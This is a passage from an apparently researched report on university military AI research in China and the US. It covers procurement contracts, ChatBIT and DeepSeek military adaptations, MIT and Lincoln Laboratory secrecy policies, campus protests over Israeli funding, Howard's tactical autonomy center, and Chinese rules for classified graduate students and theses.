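| East China Normal | Civilian | 5 | Modeling an unmanned vehicle's surroundings so that it can navigate |

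These projects are closer to use than most basic research. In the Pentagon's categories, many would probably count as 6.2 or 6.3. The Beijing Jiaotong contract is harder to judge. It could help the PLA discover when an AI system is unreliable, which might prevent accidents but might also give commanders enough confidence to use the system in combat.

The contracts were small. Among those with published values, contracts with research institutions averaged about $161,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned companies. All contracts with published values totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China's annual military spending is several hundred billion dollars.

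That total is almost certainly far too low as a measure of Chinese military AI. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified documents, and a set of notices from the first four months of 2023 is missing. More than a quarter of the notices gave no value, and for research institutions the figure was 36%. Companies that do well in public bidding can later win contracts by private invitation, which would not be counted. Money for a defense laboratory's regular operations might not be counted either.

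The notices also give little information about who within a university did the work. McFaul and colleagues describe two national research centers at Northwestern Polytechnical University that specialize in drones and large-scale data, but neither appears in the notices. The notices also don't show who within the university approved a project or whether students worked on it. Some graduate students at China's defense universities do secret research, which would be even harder to see from outside.

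A later CSET study examined thousands of the PLA's requests for bids, which contain more technical detail than award notices. The requests covered drone swarms, tools for making deepfakes, and systems that make decisions autonomously, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. They show what the army wants, which may not exist yet.

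### ChatBIT and DeepSeek

A university laboratory can sometimes do military work without a large contract or its own AI model. Anyone can download and adapt a model that a company releases openly.

Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, describes one such project. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers presented ChatBIT, a chatbot for collecting and processing military intelligence and helping commanders make decisions. They came from the Academy of Military Science (the PLA's leading research body), the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Minzu University (a civilian university in Beijing). They built ChatBIT by further training Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, on 100,000 records of military dialogue.

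It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers reported that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or whether anyone was using the system. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most large models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama 2 had already been through that kind of training at Meta's expense, and adapting a finished model takes much less data. Even if ChatBIT was unimpressive, the method was inexpensive and available to almost any university.

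Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said that any use by the PLA was unauthorized. But Dawn noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms once the model was public. In the same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use its models, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies. Meta therefore applied different terms to the US and Chinese militaries, and its restrictions had little effect in China.

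By 2025 Chinese researchers had a strong domestic alternative in DeepSeek, whose models are also openly available. A Reuters investigation, carried that October by The Jerusalem Post and Taipei Times (2025), drew on hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records. It found that a dozen PLA purchasing notices from that year referred to DeepSeek and only one to Qwen, a rival model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

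According to a patent filing, Beihang researchers were using DeepSeek to improve how a drone swarm makes decisions when it targets "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for other drones and light aircraft. Shooting down drones is often defensive, but software that coordinates a swarm against small aircraft could presumably also help the swarm attack other targets.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system, also built on DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. If the assessments are good enough for commanders to rely on, people would have little time to check them.

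Patents are weak evidence of what an army can do, but better evidence of what universities are trying to build. Reuters could not determine whether all the products in the documents existed, and researchers may patent something that never works. Over two years, the Seven Sons and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology filed 35 patent applications that mentioned the A100, a powerful chip that the United States has barred American companies from selling to China since 2022.

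### What review is on record

Neither Reuters report mentions an ethics or safety review of these projects. Reuters contacted the researchers and institutions behind ChatBIT and, a year later, the universities and companies behind the patents and papers. None of them replied, and neither did the Chinese defense ministry.

China handles patents on secret defense inventions separately, so Beihang's filing suggests that nobody judged the swarm software to need secrecy. Somebody must have decided that the work could be public, but that decision was about protecting the state's information. It does not show whether anyone considered what would happen if the software chose the wrong target or if another country copied it.

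No public evidence shows that a science and technology ethics committee reviewed ChatBIT or the Beihang project, but one could have done so privately, since these committees do not have to publish their work. The Beijing Institute of Technology or the Academy of Military Science may also have internal procedures that they do not discuss with foreign journalists. The Pentagon has also been reluctant to discuss its own weapon reviews.

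Chinese defense leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control, which in principle covers Beihang's swarm. But no public rule requires laboratories to act on that promise, for example by having someone approve a project once its software can choose targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires this kind of approval, though only from formal development onward.

### How far military-civil fusion reaches

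Many American officials and researchers distrust Chinese universities in general because of military-civil fusion. If the policy obliges every civilian laboratory to help the PLA, the difference between a state key laboratory and a defense laboratory hardly matters. Critics object that this view treats the policy's goal as if it had already been achieved.

Good evidence supports the objection. Kania, who takes the policy very seriously, told Congress's commission that its results had been uneven. Local governments announced funds worth billions of dollars but did not necessarily invest all the money. One reason China's leaders promoted the policy so insistently was that earlier attempts to join the civilian and military economies had stalled. The Party could force a company to hand over technology, but Kania doubts that coercion would work on a large scale, and found that Chinese policy relied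 mainly on incentives.

Much of the work at state key laboratories also has no obvious connection to war. According to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, 60% of the national key laboratories led by the city's institutions are in medicine, materials, information technology or biology. Some of that research could have military uses, as could much of the research at any large American university. Even Stoff and colleagues, who want Congress to restrict cooperation with Chinese defense laboratories, accept that Chinese institutions vary widely in their ability and duty to support the military.

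Either side can cite the contract study. CSET found many civilian suppliers but could not tell whether military-civil fusion was responsible. Universities may bid because they want the money. Many American professors apply for Pentagon grants for the same reason, but few people consider their universities part of the armed forces.

Some prominent civilian universities, however, have gone well beyond occasional bidding. Tsinghua has signed cooperation agreements with two state-owned missile and space companies. Shanghai Jiao Tong has agreements with state aircraft and shipbuilding companies, and in 2022 its president spoke proudly of the university's work on military-civil fusion. In a 2018 document on its program for elite universities, the Chinese government told them to join the "military-civil fusion system". The policy may not compel every laboratory to take part, but the government clearly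 wants universities to, and those that do have little reason to hide it from their own leaders.

The study also found military contracts at universities that few people had associated with the PLA. McFaul and colleagues checked 51 universities that had won at least two contracts against a public tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The institute rated 29 of them as high or very high risk because of their defense ties, and 14 as medium or low risk. The other eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, which had won five contracts, was rated low risk.

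Beihang is a weak test of this dispute because it is a defense university under the industry ministry and would probably be building military drones even without China's policy of military-civil fusion. The policy matters more at Tsinghua or East China Normal, where a laboratory may do mostly civilian research and take an occasional army contract. Public evidence shows that this happens at dozens of universities, but does not show that it happens in most state key laboratories. Outsiders have to check a laboratory's contracts, patents and partners, because neither its English name nor the national policy reliably indicates whether it does military work.

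## MIT and Howard: where students stand in US military research

Graduate students do much of the research in American university laboratories, including military-funded research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lets them work on military AI on campus if they can publish the results, and does its secret research at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate site in Lexington, Massachusetts. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., hosts a military AI center and recruits students to work there.

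### How secret research left MIT's campus

MIT once mixed secret research with teaching. After the Second World War, its Research Laboratory of Electronics took on classified projects while staying open to graduate students. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) recounts that the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for ballistic missiles, had a "thesis declassification officer" until the late 1960s. The job title suggests that some students wrote theses that outsiders could not read until an official released them.

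MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in the early 1950s to work on air defense for the armed forces. James Killian, MIT's president, did not want classified research on the main campus in Cambridge, and the electronics laboratory's secret work moved to the new site. The move left open whether a university should do such work. On March 4, 1969, during the Vietnam War, a group of faculty and students organized a research stoppage to protest the military uses of science.

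Howard Johnson, then MIT's president, appointed a panel under William Pounds, the dean of its management school, to review the Lincoln and Instrumentation laboratories. The panel looked at particular projects, including the Poseidon missile, and did not recommend closing either laboratory. It wanted more civilian research, closer ties to teaching, less classification, and a standing committee on the laboratories. It objected especially to secret project descriptions, because they kept people at MIT from knowing even what kind of work their university was doing.

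The protests continued, and the executive committee of MIT's governing board went further than the panel, barring new work on systems that the military intended to deploy as weapons. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT could not keep running the Instrumentation Laboratory under that restriction, though it would keep Lincoln. The Instrumentation Laboratory took the name of its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and became independent in 1973.

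A university board can therefore refuse weapons work, even at what Chan and colleagues call a severe financial cost. But MIT's refusal changed who ran the Draper laboratory more than what students could do. In 2002 Draper still supported 50 to 60 MIT graduate students, each supervised by an MIT professor and a Draper employee.

### The 2002 report and the present rule

From 1975, MIT required its provost, the chief academic officer, to approve in advance any classified project on campus and any thesis that needed a security clearance or review. By 2002, no provost had approved one. In 1990, MIT added that it should not single out foreign students and scholars for restrictions once they had arrived.

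After the attacks of September 11, 2001, this policy came under pressure as government officials increasingly asked to check research results for "sensitive" information, a term nobody had defined. The provost and the chair of the faculty asked a committee to reconsider the rules. The committee's chair, Sheila Widnall, was an aeronautics professor and former secretary of the Air Force.

The committee advised MIT to allow no classified research on campus. It said that no student should need a clearance to do thesis research, and that no thesis should be in an area that requires access to classified material. It also advised MIT to keep refusing contracts that let a sponsor check results for "sensitive" information.

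The MIT committee's reasons for keeping classified research off campus were mostly practical. Department heads would need clearances to judge their own staff's work, and foreign students could not enter some laboratories. Secret research would create "two separate classes of individuals" on campus, according to MIT News' *MIT panel urges off-campus sites for classified research*. A student might also find halfway through a doctorate that the government had classified the thesis. The committee's chair added in her *Testimony before the House Committee on Science* (Widnall, 2002) that science deteriorates when outsiders cannot criticize it. The committee conceded that secret projects on campus would let more professors and students help with national security, but thought the harms outweighed this benefit.

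This argument is about openness and applies equally to research on a cancer drug or a missile. It protects students from having to keep secrets, but not from working on something they consider wrong, as long as they can publish it.

Under *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support*, MIT still does not accept research contracts with clauses that would endanger its research environment, except in rare instances. The 1997 version of its open research policy allowed exceptions only when the work was crucial to MIT's educational mission and the national good demanded them. The committee's advice was stricter, since it made no exception for classified research projects on campus.

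As a general policy, students should not do thesis research on campus if they cannot publish the results, though MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication* permits delays for patents, privacy or security. MIT Libraries' *MIT Specifications for Thesis Preparation* tells students to leave enough time if an outside sponsor or agency has to review the text before it becomes public. In 2002 the committee wanted to put a research area off limits to students if security reviews of theses in that area became more than a quick check.

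Unwritten agreements are harder to control. Chan and colleagues heard that sponsors sometimes pressed professors for informal promises and suggested which graduate assistants were suitable. A student who lost a place because of such a suggestion might never find out why.

### Working at Lincoln Laboratory

Only US citizens and other authorized "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents, may do research at Lincoln Laboratory, according to MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory*. MIT warns that this rule can exclude students and postdoctoral researchers, and that a project can lose its status as fundamental research if publication is limited.

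The terms for employees are stricter still. They must hold a security clearance, which requires citizenship, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *People and Culture*. A permanent resident might therefore be able to collaborate with the laboratory but could not take a job there. (AI Forge, a military-funded program for AI safety research, has a citizenship limit too.)

Students can still get jobs at Lincoln. Beaver Works, the laboratory's center for student projects, says Lincoln employs students from MIT, Northeastern and other nearby universities in full-time "co-op" jobs, which are paid work done as part of a degree program. The laboratory has advertised a co-op job in its AI group that requires students to be able to get a Secret clearance.

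An MIT student may do secret AI research as an employee but not as part of a thesis, whereas some graduate students at China's defense universities do secret research for their degrees. Chan and colleagues defended this distinction between a student's job and education. It may be hard to maintain in practice, because a student who spends six months on classified target recognition and then writes a thesis on image recognition has to remember which ideas came from the classified work.

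Professors can work at Lincoln too. The 2002 committee was willing to let them do the classified part of a project there, provided that they told their department head if it would take them away from students, and told the provost about any complicated arrangement with another organization. It wanted them to report these things at the start of the project, as well as in their annual reports.

Suppose a professor develops a vehicle-recognition method on campus and then tests it at Lincoln on data from a military sensor. A doctoral student from India could help invent the method but could not see how well it worked on the real data. The student could still finish an open thesis using public images, but would have no part in what may be the most important test.

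In 2002, Lincoln Laboratory's contract required government approval before anyone released information from its work, classified or not. Chan and colleagues warned that professors who worked with Lincoln staff might have to submit their papers for Pentagon review even if Lincoln had not paid for the research. They wanted joint projects to have a separate fund that did not carry this condition.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory-Campus Interaction Committee is responsible for expanding joint research between the laboratory and the campus. In February 2026, MIT (2026) listed 14 committee members, including five professors and at least seven Lincoln employees, and identified none as a student. The Pounds panel had wanted a committee with a different task, which was to keep the laboratories under review.

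### The Air Force's AI program on campus

Students who don't want security clearances can still do military AI research at MIT through the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a joint program with the Department of the Air Force. At its launch, the Air Force planned to spend $15 million a year on at least 10 projects, according to Campus Technology's *MIT, Air Force Launch AI Accelerator* (2019). In May 2024, MIT and the Air Force renewed the agreement for five years, as the program announced in *Accelerating Into the Future*.

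At the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, officers and enlisted airmen join MIT faculty and students on research teams. The program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its work as fundamental research that enables "rapid prototyping" and improves Air Force operations. The program has also released large public datasets so that outside researchers can work on the same problems. Under MIT's policy, students on these projects should be able to publish, and foreign students should be able to take part.

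The program shows that an openness rule can allow a student to work beside an Air Force officer and write software that the Air Force hopes to use. The original plan also included specialists in ethics and technology policy on the teams. They may well have influenced projects, but being on a team does not by itself give them the power to stop one.

At the launch, Maria Zuber, then MIT's vice president for research, spoke of researchers "who choose to participate". Professors choose their sponsors, but graduate assistants have less choice, because they may be able to decline only if their professor has other funding.

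### The protests over Israeli military money

The best recent evidence of what military research MIT students can see and stop involves a foreign and much smaller sponsor, the Israeli Ministry of Defense. Protests over the war in Gaza began at MIT in late 2023, and many of the protesters wanted MIT to end its research for the ministry. *No more MIT research for Israel's Ministry of Defense* (2024), an opinion article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that members of the graduate student union passed a resolution calling for this in April 2024, with 70.5% in favor.

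Students also set up a protest camp that spring. Police cleared it on May 10 and arrested 10 people. One organizer, a graduate worker, told GBH (2024), a Boston public broadcaster, that the camp had been peaceful. By June 6, MIT was handling 66 disciplinary cases connected with campus tensions over the war, according to its *Archive of updates from campus*. Not all of these cases were about research.

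The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database* (2025) reports that a coalition of student and faculty groups counted more than $3.7 million from the ministry since 2015, for work that included drone swarms and underwater surveillance. MIT said in May 2024 that only three contracts were active, worth $180,000 in total. Both figures could be right, since the coalition counted about a decade of funding and MIT counted only the contracts active at the time. Both are small compared with the Air Force's planned $15 million a year.

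The sharpest dispute was over Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In ScheerPost (2024), protesters said they wrote to Rus and then emailed the graduate students in her laboratory about the Israeli connection and other possible funding. In October 2024 they delivered a second letter to her office, chanting and handing out flyers. An opinion article in The Tech the next month said her research had military uses.

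In *Letter regarding events at CSAIL*, MIT's provost and chancellor, Barnhart and Nobles, replied that the project concerned a way of compressing data that could improve many kinds of robots, and that anyone could read the results. They also said protesters had crossed a line by targeting individuals, and that MIT had referred students to its disciplinary committee.

The Tech then retracted the article. In *NOTICE*, the newspaper's publisher, Montemayor (2024), said that the US government had funded the grant through a partnership with the Israeli ministry, and that the work was basic mathematics that nobody could deploy on drones in the way the protesters claimed. The Tech had identified the errors with help from Rus, so this was not an independent finding. The Intercept reported that the ministry had sponsored several MIT projects with Pentagon money, which may explain why each side thought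 the other was wrong about the funding.

MIT's defense is convincing on secrecy, but it only partly answers the protesters. Publishable mathematics can have military uses, and many of the protesters objected to the sponsor as much as to the subject. MIT's chancellor's office said there were "compelling reasons" not to end agreements that individual professors had made lawfully. The protesters pointed out that MIT had ended its relationship with Skoltech, a Russian institute, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. MIT gave the affected researchers temporary funding to continue their work, according to The Tech's *Research for human rights abuses* (2024), another opinion article. Skoltech was a partner of the whole university rather than the sponsor of one professor's grant, but the case shows that MIT can stop research with a foreign partner and look after the students involved.

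MIT also made its funding harder to see. After the coalition used an internal grant database for its report, MIT restricted access to it, and in 2025 it stopped publishing the "Brown Book", its list of sponsored research. A spokesperson said this brought MIT's reporting into line with federal requirements and normal practice. Mila Halgren, a postdoctoral researcher and protester, said people at MIT could no longer look up who paid for research there. MIT's openness policy protects the right to publish results but evidently does not guarantee students a list of sponsors.

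The protests continued in 2025. Megha Vemuri, president of that year's graduating class, gave a speech criticizing MIT's ties to the ministry, and MIT then punished her. Jewish Voice for Peace defended her in *JVP Academic Council Condemns MIT’s Punishment of its Class President’s Courageous Speech* (2025). In July someone spray-painted threats on the building where Rus works. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, believed outsiders were responsible. In a letter that WHDH, a Boston television station, published in full, she said the disputed grant had ended in November 2024, on schedule and not because of pressure.

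The protesters had one apparent success that summer, after votes and a protest camp had not persuaded the university. Students found a way around the database restrictions and publicized an Israeli military grant held by Markus Buehler, an engineering professor, who withdrew from it shortly afterward. The Intercept's *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* (2025) credits the students, although it does not quote Buehler. MIT tightened access to the database again, and its police barred a lecturer and former student from campus for unauthorized use of the data.

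### Howard brings students in

Howard's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy is the first University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) led by a historically Black university, and the first that the Air Force has sponsored. Tactical autonomy is the ability of machines to carry out military tasks with little human supervision. The institute studies how to build trust between people and machines, how different machines can work together, and how autonomous systems can help with cyber defense and logistics.

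Howard leads eight other historically Black institutions: Jackson State, Tuskegee, Hampton, Bowie State, Norfolk State, Delaware State and Florida Memorial universities, and Tougaloo College. The work takes place on their campuses as well as Howard's.

Howard's contract is worth up to $90 million and runs to January 31, 2028, according to bdpatoday, a magazine for Black technology professionals. The Air Force commits the money one task order at a time, and the first order was for just under $3 million. Howard University's *Building the UARC* puts annual income at $18 million, or the full $90 million over five years. The Department of Defense's *Howard University Will Be Lead Institution for New Research Center* (2023) gives $12 million a year, or $60 million in all. The higher figure may be the ceiling and the lower one the amount officials expected to spend.

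The Air Force's chief scientist sponsored the institute when it began, with a management office and a steering board drawn from the Pentagon's partners. As at other UARCs, the sponsor has more formal say over the work than students or faculty do.

Students are part of the purpose of the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy. The Air Force wants a larger and more diverse supply of scientists and engineers, and Howard expects the money to bring in more doctoral students and lead to new courses and degrees. On its website, the institute counts student researchers from all nine institutions among its workforce. Its home page does not set out internship terms, citizenship requirements, an ethics review or a publication policy. Those rules may be in task orders or in each university's policies.

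The missing publication policy matters because some of the institute's work may not be fundamental research. The Air Force wants it to help turn research into practical applications, and projects close to practical use are more likely to fall under export controls or involve controlled unclassified information (CUI). Either could keep a foreign student off a project or delay a thesis. Howard could adopt a rule like MIT's, since the Pentagon's 2010 management plan binds a center to its parent university's limits.

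There is a strong case for bringing these students in. About 30% of African American professionals in science and engineering graduated from historically Black colleges and universities, but those institutions get only a small fraction of the Pentagon's research money, as Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said when he announced the center. Long-term funding can pay for laboratories and professors that a short grant cannot. If these universities refused military money on principle, it would probably go to richer universities, whose students would get the experience and the jobs.

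The case for investing in these universities is stronger than the case for making autonomy the subject of the research. Civilian agencies could also pay for laboratories and doctoral places. A student whose best chance of a research career is a military project is also poorly placed to object to it, particularly at a small college with few other laboratories.

### When a student objects

Suppose a doctoral student in the second year of a campus image-recognition project learns that the sponsor hopes to use the software to select targets. The student is a research assistant, so the grant pays their wages and tuition. Nothing about the project is secret, and the student could publish all of it.

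The easiest step for a student is probably to ask for another project, especially if the professor has a second grant. Changing advisers is harder. The student may lose a year's work and has to find a new adviser with funding and an interest in the subject, while the old adviser's opinion still matters to future employers. Temporary funding would make the change much easier. MIT provided it when it ended its relationship with Skoltech, but that was the university's decision, not a student's. A gap between advisers can put a foreign student's visa status at risk, because a student visa generally requires full-time enrollment.

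The student could also stay and refuse the part of the work that seems wrong. A sympathetic professor might agree, but another could treat this as a refusal to do the job. MIT's open research policy would not help, because it gives students no right to turn down publishable work because of its purpose. A student could try to use MIT's general policies on interrupted research appointments and on retaliation, which *14.0 Research Policies and Public and Private Support* lists alongside its research rules. Refusing is much easier before accepting the position, but the student would need to know by then who the sponsor is and what it wants.

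A union offers more protection than a student has alone, but a resolution like the one in April 2024 does not bind the university. A union contract would have to guarantee another assignment at the same pay to give an assistant a real right to refuse military research. Winning such a clause could take years, and some members would worry about their own military grants. Without one, the union could still help a student whose employer broke another part of the contract. Students at Howard's institute would have this option only if a union represented them.

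Speaking out is the most public choice, and at MIT it has had the clearest result. Kornbluth has said that people may ask questions about a colleague's research and funding, but not harass or intimidate anyone. Under that standard, a student should be safe writing an article about a sponsor but may not be safe chanting outside a professor's office. Discipline after campus protests and related activities has included suspensions, expulsions and bans from campus, according to MIT's *Fact Sheet* on its support for Jewish students and staff.

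Foreign students risk detention and the loss of their visas as well as university discipline. In March 2025 federal agents detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, a few miles from MIT, after the government revoked her visa. She had co-written a student newspaper article criticizing Tufts over Israel. A judge later ordered her release, but a foreign student at MIT could reasonably conclude that even writing a newspaper article was too dangerous.

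A student who is a US citizen and has a co-op job at Lincoln Laboratory can resign and say in general terms that military AI is wrong, but revealing classified details of the project to explain why would be a crime.

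## Secret research and graduate students at China's defense universities

Unlike an MIT student, a graduate student in China can do secret research on campus, as a "classified graduate student" (涉密研究生). The State Council Academic Degrees Committee set the national rules in 2016 in its measures on classified graduate students and theses (*涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法*), which the education ministry and the state secrecy bureau also signed. The measures cover students who work directly on projects involving state secrets, or who come across a fair number of secrets in their studies. Civilian universities and the defense universities under the industry ministry follow these rules, while military academies have their own.

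### Who decides what is secret

A Chinese university needs a secrecy qualification before it can do classified weapons research. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker* lists Harbin Institute of Technology with "Top Secret" credentials and Peking University with "Secret" ones. Peking University is civilian, so a university can hold the qualification without being part of the defense system.

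China classifies state secrets as top secret (绝密), secret (机密) or confidential (秘密), though some English translations call the lowest level "secret". The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科学技术保密规定* (2015) sets out who may assign these levels to research. Central and provincial government bodies, and organizations they authorize, can classify research at any level. A university without this authority has to ask the body above it. In a university that has it, the head and the people the head appoints decide. They should do so when a project begins and when experts evaluate the results, and they have to specify the level, the duration, the parts that need protecting and who may know about them.

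Chinese officials may classify research if a leak could weaken national defense, make Chinese science less competitive, hold back the economy, or damage the country's reputation or foreign relations. These grounds are much broader than national security, the test in America's Directive 189, but neither standard considers whether the research is dangerous. Officials may not classify research that is already public.

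Staff who handle secrets must accept training and inspections, and report to their secrecy office before joining exchanges with foreigners. They need a secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or speak at a conference. If they produce something that should be secret, they must protect it first and then ask for it to be classified. In return, employers must not deny them a prize or promotion because they cannot publish their work.

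The 2015 rules leave defense research to the departments in charge of it, which set their own rules. The 2015 rules are therefore only a guide to how a secret drone project probably works, and the rules that actually govern the project may be stricter or may be secret.

China also revised its State Secrets Law in 2024, effective May 1. The revision added "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked. University research outside the three levels of secrecy may therefore still be restricted. The nearest American equivalent to work secrets is controlled unclassified information (CUI).

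The Communist Party has a direct role in secrecy work at universities, even at an agricultural university. Northwest A&F University's provisional secrecy rules (*西北农林科技大学保密工作暂行办法*) place its secrecy committee under the university's Party committee.

### Becoming a classified student

Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics would prefer to keep graduate students out of secret research. Its 2018 trial rules for classified students, *南京航空航天大学涉密研究生管理办法（试行）*, say that students move around a great deal and are hard to track after graduation. Master's students, in principle, may not do secret work at all. If a doctoral student joins a secret project, for example on drones that can keep formation after losing part of the swarm, the department should keep the student away from the most sensitive parts.

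A doctoral student who will do secret research must be a Chinese citizen without permanent residence abroad, and may not be married to anyone from Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan or a foreign country. The graduate school and the student's department check the student's political views, character, past studies and jobs, close relationships and foreign contacts. The student then has to pass an exam on secrecy, get the graduate school's approval and sign a pledge. All this should happen before the research starts, and national rules require the university to explain the student's obligations beforehand.

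The political vetting can be quite specific. The 2018 secrecy rules of Nanchang Hangkong University, an aviation university in southern China (*南昌航空大学涉密人员保密管理规定*), exclude anyone who has spread statements damaging to the reputation of the Party and state, or joined a protest or strike against them. This may well keep out people who would leak, but it probably also keeps out some of those most willing to tell a superior that a project is a bad idea.

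Once approved, the student hands over their passport to the university and needs permission to go abroad. Within a week of coming back, they must return the passport and submit a written report on how they followed the secrecy rules while away. Attending a conference inside China also requires the supervisor's approval if foreigners are taking part. The student must complete at least four hours of secrecy training a year. They cannot publish a paper or release information about their research until the supervisor agrees and the university has reviewed it.

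Students under these restrictions have access to only a small part of the secrets. Under the national rules, they should generally see nothing above the confidential level, although a supervisor can apply for access to secret material. The Nanjing university is stricter. The leader of a secret-level project must divide the tasks so that students avoid secret material, and students may not work on top secret projects at all.

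Other institutions also divide projects up. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院大学涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理实施细则*, its detailed rules on classified students, tell supervisors to break a secret project into parts before bringing students in, so that each learns as little as possible. This is a sensible protection against leaks and leaves more of a student's work open to publication. But a student who knows only about keeping drones in formation may not know what the swarm is for or whether it is safe.

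### The secret thesis

Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics does not allow most students who do secret research to write a secret thesis. Under its 2021 rules on classified theses, *南京航空航天大学涉密学位论文管理规定*, the student must already have clearance and must have been sent to study for the degree by an employer. The supervisor also needs clearance, and the topic must be one that the student cannot make safe for publication by removing the secrets. The employer must certify that all the secret content comes from work done on its own premises.

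This is close to MIT's separation of secret work from education. The student on the drone project, who has no employer, would have to write an open thesis and leave out anything secret. An engineer from a missile company could write a secret thesis about their job.

Civilian universities can be more permissive on paper than defense universities:

| University | Type | Rule on classified theses |
|---|---|---|
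| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | Seven Sons | Confidential level only, by students with an employer |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Seven Sons | Doctoral theses; in principle, no master's theses |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | Civilian | Confidential and secret levels |
| Jilin | Civilian | All three levels, including top secret |
| Central South | Civilian | Required for any thesis that involves a secret project, including early weapons research |

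The last two rows come from the rules on classified theses at Jilin University (*吉林大学研究生涉密学位论文管理办法*) and Central South University (*中南大学研究生涉密学位论文保密管理暂行规定*, 2015). The Central South rules predate the national ones, and the university may have changed them since. Defense universities may be stricter because they have more secrets to protect. Before the national rules, several theses with secrecy markings had appeared on the internet.

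Universities generally decide a thesis's classification before the student formally proposes the topic. At Peking University, the student applies, the supervisor suggests a level, and an official in the student's department decides, subject to a check by the university's Advanced Technology Research Institute. Peking University's *北京大学研究生涉密学位论文保密管理规定* (2022) bars secrets from a thesis's title and abstract. When the secrets come from a project outside the university, Tsinghua University's *清华大学研究生学位论文保密管理办法* (2021) generally makes the outside organization responsible for secrecy and has the supervisor sign a pledge. Tsinghua professors could therefore supervise secret research over which the university has little control.

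The student writes the secret parts of the thesis on a computer approved for classified work and saves them only on numbered disks that the university has bought. Copies go to the examiners in sealed packages by confidential courier, and the university collects them afterwards. At the Nanjing university, everyone who examines the thesis must have clearance. At Jilin, students also propose their thesis topics in closed sessions.

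Secrecy also changes who judges the quality of the work. Under Northwestern Polytechnical University's rules on thesis reviews, *西北工业大学关于学位论文送审及评阅意见的处理办法*, an ordinary doctoral thesis goes to eight reviewers, three of whom do not know who wrote it. A classified thesis goes to seven, and none of the reviews are blind. Seven reviewers is still a substantial check, but a specialized military field may have few people with clearance, and they are likely to know the author's supervisor.

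The Nanjing university can keep a thesis secret for up to ten years. During that time, the thesis cannot compete for thesis prizes, and its author may not keep a copy. Even after ten years, it needs another secrecy review before anyone can publish it.

### Graduation and the defense industry

Before leaving, a classified student returns all secret material, tells the university where they will work, and signs another secrecy agreement. A restriction period (脱密期) follows. At the Nanjing university, graduates in this period may not go abroad without permission, work for a foreign organization or a wholly foreign-owned company, or apply for foreign residence.

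Students who do secret research are also supposed to work for the government, a defense company or a mainly publicly owned company, which then supervises them. A student who wants to join a private AI company instead has to stop secret work a year before graduating. If the restriction period still is not over, the university supervises the student until it is. The rules do not specify the length of this period, but the year's notice suggests that it is often about a year for students. This must discourage some people from leaving military research, although a determined student can still leave.

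Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Beihang are among the Seven Sons of National Defense. The other five are the Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. ASPI's research found that the seven sent about a third of their graduates into the defense sector, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. Harbin Institute of Technology alone spent nearly as much on defense research as the Australian government did. Northwestern Polytechnical had the highest share of graduates in defense, at 41%, according to The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities*.

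CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities. State-owned defense companies had directly hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of them, and three quarters of these recruits came from the Seven Sons. The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees.

These figures, which are several years old, show that the Seven Sons are the arms industry's main source of elite recruits. But if ASPI's estimate is right, about two thirds of their graduates went elsewhere, so not every student there is a future weapons scientist. The figures do not include how many of the graduates had done secret research as students.

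### The 2018 weapons class

In 2018 the Beijing Institute of Technology recruited 27 boys and four girls, all aged 18 or under, for a four-year "experimental program for intelligent weapons systems". Chen's South China Morning Post report, *China's brightest children are being recruited to develop AI 'killer bots'*, quoted an expert in international science policy who called the course "extremely powerful and troubling".

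The university chose the 31 students from more than 5,000 candidates. A professor there said it wanted creative, persistent and patriotic students, and that "a passion for developing new weapons is a must", according to Computing's *China recruits "patriotic" teenagers to work on AI weapons*. Each student would have two mentors, one from the university and one from the defense industry. After a semester of introductory courses, they would specialize in a field such as mechanical engineering, electronics or overall weapon design, according to *China recruits 31 ‘patriotic’ teens for training in AI weapons program* (2018).

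No later public account of the class has been found. If it ran as planned, the students graduated in 2022 and may now be finishing doctorates or designing weapons. The university could also have renamed the program, merged it into an ordinary degree or dropped it after the bad publicity. In May 2025 the university opened a School of AI at a forum attended by Huawei, Tencent and Baidu (Beijing Institute of Technology, *BIT hosts the AI Transformation and Science Education Innovation Forum*, 2025). The school has no known connection to the 2018 class.

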